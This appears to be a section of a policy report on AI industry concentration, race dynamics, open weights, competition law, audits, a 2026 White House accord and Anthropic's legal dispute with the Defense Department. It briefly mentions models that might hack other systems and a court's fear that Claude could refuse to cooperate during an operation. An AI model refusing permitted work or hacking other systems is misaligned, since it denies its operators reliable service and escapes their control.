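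Even two firms may race, but they may also hold back without a rule requiring it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. In the model, the firms always race when this risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or holding back can last, and at high risk racing is no longer in their interest. Holding back becomes harder if a firm can hide its newest models for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

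Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but each team in their model makes a single choice, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching and can respond to each other, so what they learn can support restraint. Labs do react to one another over months and years, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is the better guide to whether labs should disclose what their models can do.

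Evidence from real people is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players considered their opponent's earlier choices and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. If executives behave similarly, a lab that is behind may be more dangerous than the leader, and an industry with more labs will have more that are behind. But the experiment leaves out the lawyers, colleagues and customers who might restrain an executive.

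Those restraints are also the main reply to the race argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can push companies towards collective danger, but points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result. For example, a bank won't buy a model that leaks its customers' data. But AI companies' customers mostly pay for safety that protects them, and a model that helps a stranger build a weapon may still serve the bank well. A monopolist could also be careless without pressure from rivals. Its staff could misjudge a warning sign, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

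### Three developers or twenty

Even if competition did not affect how companies behave, more developers would mean more chances for one of them to do something reckless. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of recklessly releasing a dangerous model. The chance of at least one reckless release is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, with three developers and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, with twenty.

Independence is a strong assumption because the labs hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar methods and face the same commercial pressure. If they all rely on the same flawed safety test, they may fail together. The table keeps each lab's chance of failure at 5% and changes only how far the failures share a cause.

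| How the failures are related | At least one of three | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14% | 64% |
| A 3% chance that all fail together; otherwise independent | 9% | 36% |
| All fail together or none does | 5% | 5% |

The number of developers matters less as they have more in common. A shared failure can still do harm, since twenty reckless releases at once could be much worse than one.

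The 5% may itself depend on the number of developers. The race models suggest it would rise as more joined. Public scrutiny and competition for careful customers might lower it, but for twenty independent developers to be as safe as three at 5%, each one's chance would have to fall to about 0.8%, less than a sixth of the original figure.

Developers also differ in how much risk they pose. If two each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster and the third has a 13% chance, the average is still 5% and the chance that at least one does is about 15%. Removing the worst developer cuts that to 2%, while removing one of the careful ones leaves it at 14%. A merger or licence that reduces the number of developers therefore does little to reduce the risk unless it removes the reckless ones, and the richest companies aren't necessarily the most careful.

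The calculation so far treats all reckless releases as equally harmful. Misconduct by one of three developers might do ten times as much damage as misconduct by one of twenty, because more people depend on each company and fewer rivals can limit the harm. If the smaller company's misconduct does 1 unit of damage, twenty developers cause an expected 1 unit (20 × 5% × 1), while three cause 1.5 (3 × 5% × 10). Concentration then increases the expected damage, even though misconduct happens less often. But if any reckless release could kill everyone, a large company can't do ten times the damage of a small one, so having fewer developers is again safer.

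### Wide access as a defence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can keep powerful AI in a few hands for long. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread because people had to reorganise their work around them. They expect AI to spread slowly too, leaving time to adapt, and want governments to use that time to build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

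They object to restricting AI, which they call nonproliferation, partly on practical grounds. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, calls nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". If a thief copies a secret model or a new company learns to build one, the protection is gone. Narayanan adds in slides for the World Bank that restriction makes the eventual shock more sudden. For example, a model that finds 1,000 flaws in common software is less dangerous if defenders have already used similar models to fix 900 of them.

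The objection is also political. Narayanan argues that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power, and so weaken the institutions a society needs in a crisis. He counts a free press and fair labour markets among the best protections against catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mostly protect the profits of established firms.

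Defenders of open-weight models add that anyone can study and adapt them, and can keep using them if the maker goes bankrupt or changes the terms. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions with more computers could keep small malicious users in check. He also had a commercial motive, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's closed technology the way it depends on Apple's phones.

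Gan's race model provides some unexpected support. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and all would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Companies that release open-weight models fall far short of this, because they usually keep their newest research private and release their models late enough to keep a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

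The main reply is that a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. Users can train away its refusals, and the company can't cut off anyone who misuses it. Resilience also works much better against some dangers than others. A software company can release a fix within days, but a new vaccine normally takes months or years, and people have to agree to take it. A model that helps with hacking may therefore be safe to share long before one that helps make a virus. A developer can also give defenders early access without publishing the model, which provides some of the benefit with less risk.

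The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about jobs in 2035, but doubts that slow change at work tells us much about how far AI might eventually transform human life. A technology that takes decades to reach most offices can still do great harm quickly if one lab or criminal group uses it.

Open weights also spread power less than their defenders sometimes imply, because most users of large models still depend on the few companies that make and rent out the chips.

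### Speed, defence and trust

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI capabilities will grow. If growth is slow, a lab with a six-month lead has a slightly better product, and its rivals will catch up before it can do much with the lead. If AI speeds up research tenfold, six months of work produces what would normally take five years. A lead that size makes exclusive access frightening and the prize big enough to justify the race models' assumptions. Frontier employees' request for tools to slow development, and Anthropic's uncertainty in November about whether its models had crossed its research threshold, make it harder to rely on slow growth than it was in 2025. Neither refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is mainly about how quickly society adopts AI.

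People also disagree about how well defence can keep up with attacks. Those who expect good AI to stop bad AI want many capable developers, because each is a possible defender, while those who think one attacker could do irreversible damage want as few as possible. Both can be right about different capabilities. This is a good reason to decide access case by case, because a rule that treats coding help and virus design alike will be wrong about one of them.

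Whom to trust is harder to settle with evidence. AI Now doesn't trust the companies, and Davidson and colleagues don't trust anyone who could act without other people's help. The argument for fewer developers depends on some trust in those that remain. The companies' record gives limited grounds for that trust, because their own managers make most of the decisions to pause or release and outsiders can seldom check them. The argument for open weights depends on trusting that the many well-meaning people can protect everyone from the few with bad intentions.

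More openness about what the labs have built would help with most of these worries. Davidson and colleagues want outside audits to look for secret loyalties, and Fudenberg and Koh find that rivals can hold back more easily when neither can hide its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor consider reducing uncertainty about AI an important policy goal in itself. A lab can disclose what its models can do without publishing their weights or explaining how to copy them.

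## What governments can do about private control of AI

Governments can block mergers, split companies up, build their own data centres, require audits and choose what they buy. Most of these powers affect which companies exist or what they must disclose, and few change who makes decisions inside a lab. The most forceful American action so far came in 2026, when the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on military use.

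### Merger and competition law

A competition authority can stop a merger or attach conditions to it, but first it has to show that the deal counts as a merger. Cloud companies have mostly bought minority stakes in labs and signed supply contracts with them, so authorities have often found that they had no power to act.

| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), March 2025 | Not a reviewable merger, because Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |
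| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, 2024 | No lasting change of control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | Counted as a merger, but cleared |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | Dropped after the EU's top court limited the Commission's power to take such cases |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small |
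| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's ties to OpenAI in December 2023, just after Altman's return. It decided that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had never controlled it. That is a defensible reading of the law, since Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. But Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff had helped defeat that board, and merger law isn't designed to deal with that kind of power.

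In the United States, the FTC's 2025 study of cloud partnerships led to a report but no lawsuit. The Justice Department went further. After winning its case over Google's search monopoly, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department withdrew the request in March 2025, saying that a forced sale might have unintended consequences for the AI industry.

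Even a successful case would only have kept a lab independent of one investor. The lab would still have needed another company's computers, and an independent lab can still have a founder whom nobody can dismiss.

The FTC's latest inquiry concerns safety. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the agency was investigating both companies. In October it confirmed that it had sent them subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who says the FTC is looking for breaches of consumer protection law. The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material, and plans to question top executives.

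A consumer protection case can punish a company for misleading people about its safety, which might make published promises harder to break, but it wouldn't normally change who appoints the directors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, so he is investigating two companies while helping to carry out a policy of cooperating with them.

### Separating clouds from models

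Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, want to regulate AI more like railways and utilities. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they propose rules to stop companies that control one layer of the industry, such as cloud computing, from using it to dominate another, such as models. The strictest rule is structural separation, which bars a company from owning both layers. Congress similarly barred railways in 1906 from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Otherwise, a railway that owned coal mines could overcharge rival mines or leave their coal at the station.

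Applied strictly, the rule would make Google choose between its cloud business and its Gemini models, and SpaceX would have to stop either building models or renting computers to Anthropic. Labs would no longer depend on suppliers that compete with them. But Google DeepMind would lose the parent company that funds it and would have to raise money from investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the race models are right, adding another lab under pressure to raise money could also make the industry less careful.

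A milder rule would let cloud companies keep their labs but require them to serve rival labs on equal terms. This is hard to apply when chips are scarce. Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of computing, and its own lab and two rivals want 60 each. An equal split gives each lab about 33, so the company's own lab gets only a third of the capacity the company paid for, and the company has less reason to build more. The rule would also need a safety exception, because a supplier's freedom to cut off a reckless lab is one of the few outside checks on that lab.

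### Public compute

A government that owned enough computers could let universities and small companies work on AI without relying on Amazon or Google for computing power. So far, public supercomputers are much too small to produce a rival to the leading labs. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100. That is about 0.3% of the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

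In 2025 the European Union proposed a larger project of up to five "gigafactories", which companies would help to pay for, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five were built, each of their 500,000 chips would have to do the work of about three and a half H100s to match the computing power OpenAI was already using in December 2025.

Public compute also does nothing about chip supply, the narrowest bottleneck, because governments buy from the same few makers as the labs. Its best use is probably to let researchers independent of the labs study and test models. That takes far less hardware than training a frontier model, and it would give auditors and regulators a source of expertise outside the labs.

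### Audits and disclosure

Disclosure laws leave a company's owners in charge but give outsiders more information about what they do. California's SB 53, which also contains the whistleblower rules described earlier, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and creates a state office to oversee them. Illinois legislators have also taken up audits and disclosure in SB 315.

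The European Union's AI Act is more demanding on paper. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in 2025. A company that signs the code must give somebody responsibility for each serious risk and assign oversight to a supervisory board or a similar independent body. It must also normally bring in independent evaluators.

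European penalties are large enough for directors to notice. The maximum fine for these developers is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $30 billion of revenue could be fined up to $900 million, while most breaches of SB 53 carry a maximum of $1 million per violation. But a board that fully complies with the code can still decide to release a model that outsiders consider dangerous.

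A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. Under SB 813, another California bill from that year, state-approved private organisations would certify AI developers. An early version also gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but they might choose whichever certifier was easiest to satisfy.

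### The White House accord

The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

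Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, during training and after release, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord has no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and no penalty for breaking it. But the signatories conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

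Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline at about the start of February 2027.

On 3 December officials met the six companies and set the first deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

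These dates make the accord more than symbolic, because anyone can check in January whether each company has named an auditor. Musk controls SpaceX's board, so a board committee is most needed there but likely to have the least effect. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety committees, so the auditor is the more important addition for them, provided it has good access and can publish its findings.

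### When rivals agree to slow down

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for embedded evaluators, cooperation between countries, and coordination within the industry on the pace of AI progress. Companies that coordinate their pace risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to produce less is one of the clearest examples of a banned agreement.

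A slowdown would cost customers money. Suppose a new generation of models would cut the price of some task from $10 to $6, and customers buy 100 million such tasks a month. If the leading labs agree to delay it for six months, those customers pay $2.4 billion more. Meanwhile, the labs can spend less on training and keep selling their old models at high margins. A court would have good reason to suspect a cartel, even if everyone involved sincerely feared a catastrophe.

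Safety isn't a good defence to an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers competing on price would design unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. A closer precedent is the government's 1969 lawsuit accusing the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, which the carmakers settled. Both the alleged conspiracy and an AI slowdown involve rivals agreeing not to develop a technology quickly, though the conspiracy would have harmed the public and a slowdown might protect it.

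Labs can still do a good deal without breaking the law. Each can pause on its own, as several did in 2026, and watch its rivals before deciding whether to resume. Labs can also share safety research and agree on testing standards. Courts normally judge this kind of cooperation by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. They would probably treat the regular meetings on standards promised in the White House accord the same way, but the meetings would become much riskier legally if executives used them to discuss release dates.

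A joint slowdown would need firmer legal cover:

- **A letter from the Justice Department.** The department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan. This wouldn't stop a customer or an excluded rival from suing for three times its losses.
- **The Defense Production Act.** This law lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but would have to argue that slower AI development serves national defence.
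- **A new law.** Congress could exempt a supervised agreement, or simply limit how fast every lab may proceed. With a legal limit, the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves.

Informal encouragement from the government wouldn't protect companies from an antitrust suit. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known about it and approved. Trump's signature on the accord therefore doesn't protect the signatories.

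A legal limit looks like the best of these options because it would bind even labs that refused to join an agreement. But it also gives the government the most power over the companies, and the government's dispute with Anthropic made it clearer how it might use that power.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used its models.

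The facts come mostly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which describes nearly all of them as undisputed. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with surveillance.

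On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

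Losing the contract would have done Anthropic little harm, since $200 million over two years is at most $50 million per half-year, or 0.3% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more threatening, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and are also major suppliers and sales partners of Anthropic. Since so few companies can supply a frontier lab, a government can put pressure on the lab through its suppliers without acting directly on its board or shareholders.

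Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two different laws.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is malicious intent necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
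| Effect | Court permanently blocked the broad designation | Department can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which it had backed away from. She also pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he declared it a threat. The government was still discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model.

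Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court in Washington concluded Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, partly because it had refused to answer questions from researchers at another agency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

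The example of the refused questions is weak because Lin found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description is equally true of other companies' models, as the government conceded in California.

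The government has a serious case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Voters can't remove Amodei, and a general shouldn't have to wonder during a battle whether a contract allows an order. Lin agreed that the department could buy from whomever it liked. But allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law, which the executive branch interprets first, often in secret.

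If Anthropic had given in, its power to set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would have passed to Hegseth, without giving Congress or the public any more say. Competition between labs didn't protect those limits either. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI signed its own deal soon after the blacklisting.

The ruling in Washington could affect other labs. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may be able to use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A board or trust that wants to limit how customers use a model would then have to consider whether the government might exclude the company for doing so. Contractors that rely on Claude also face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic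 wins, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early October, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it wouldn't have to start again even if Anthropic won completely in court.
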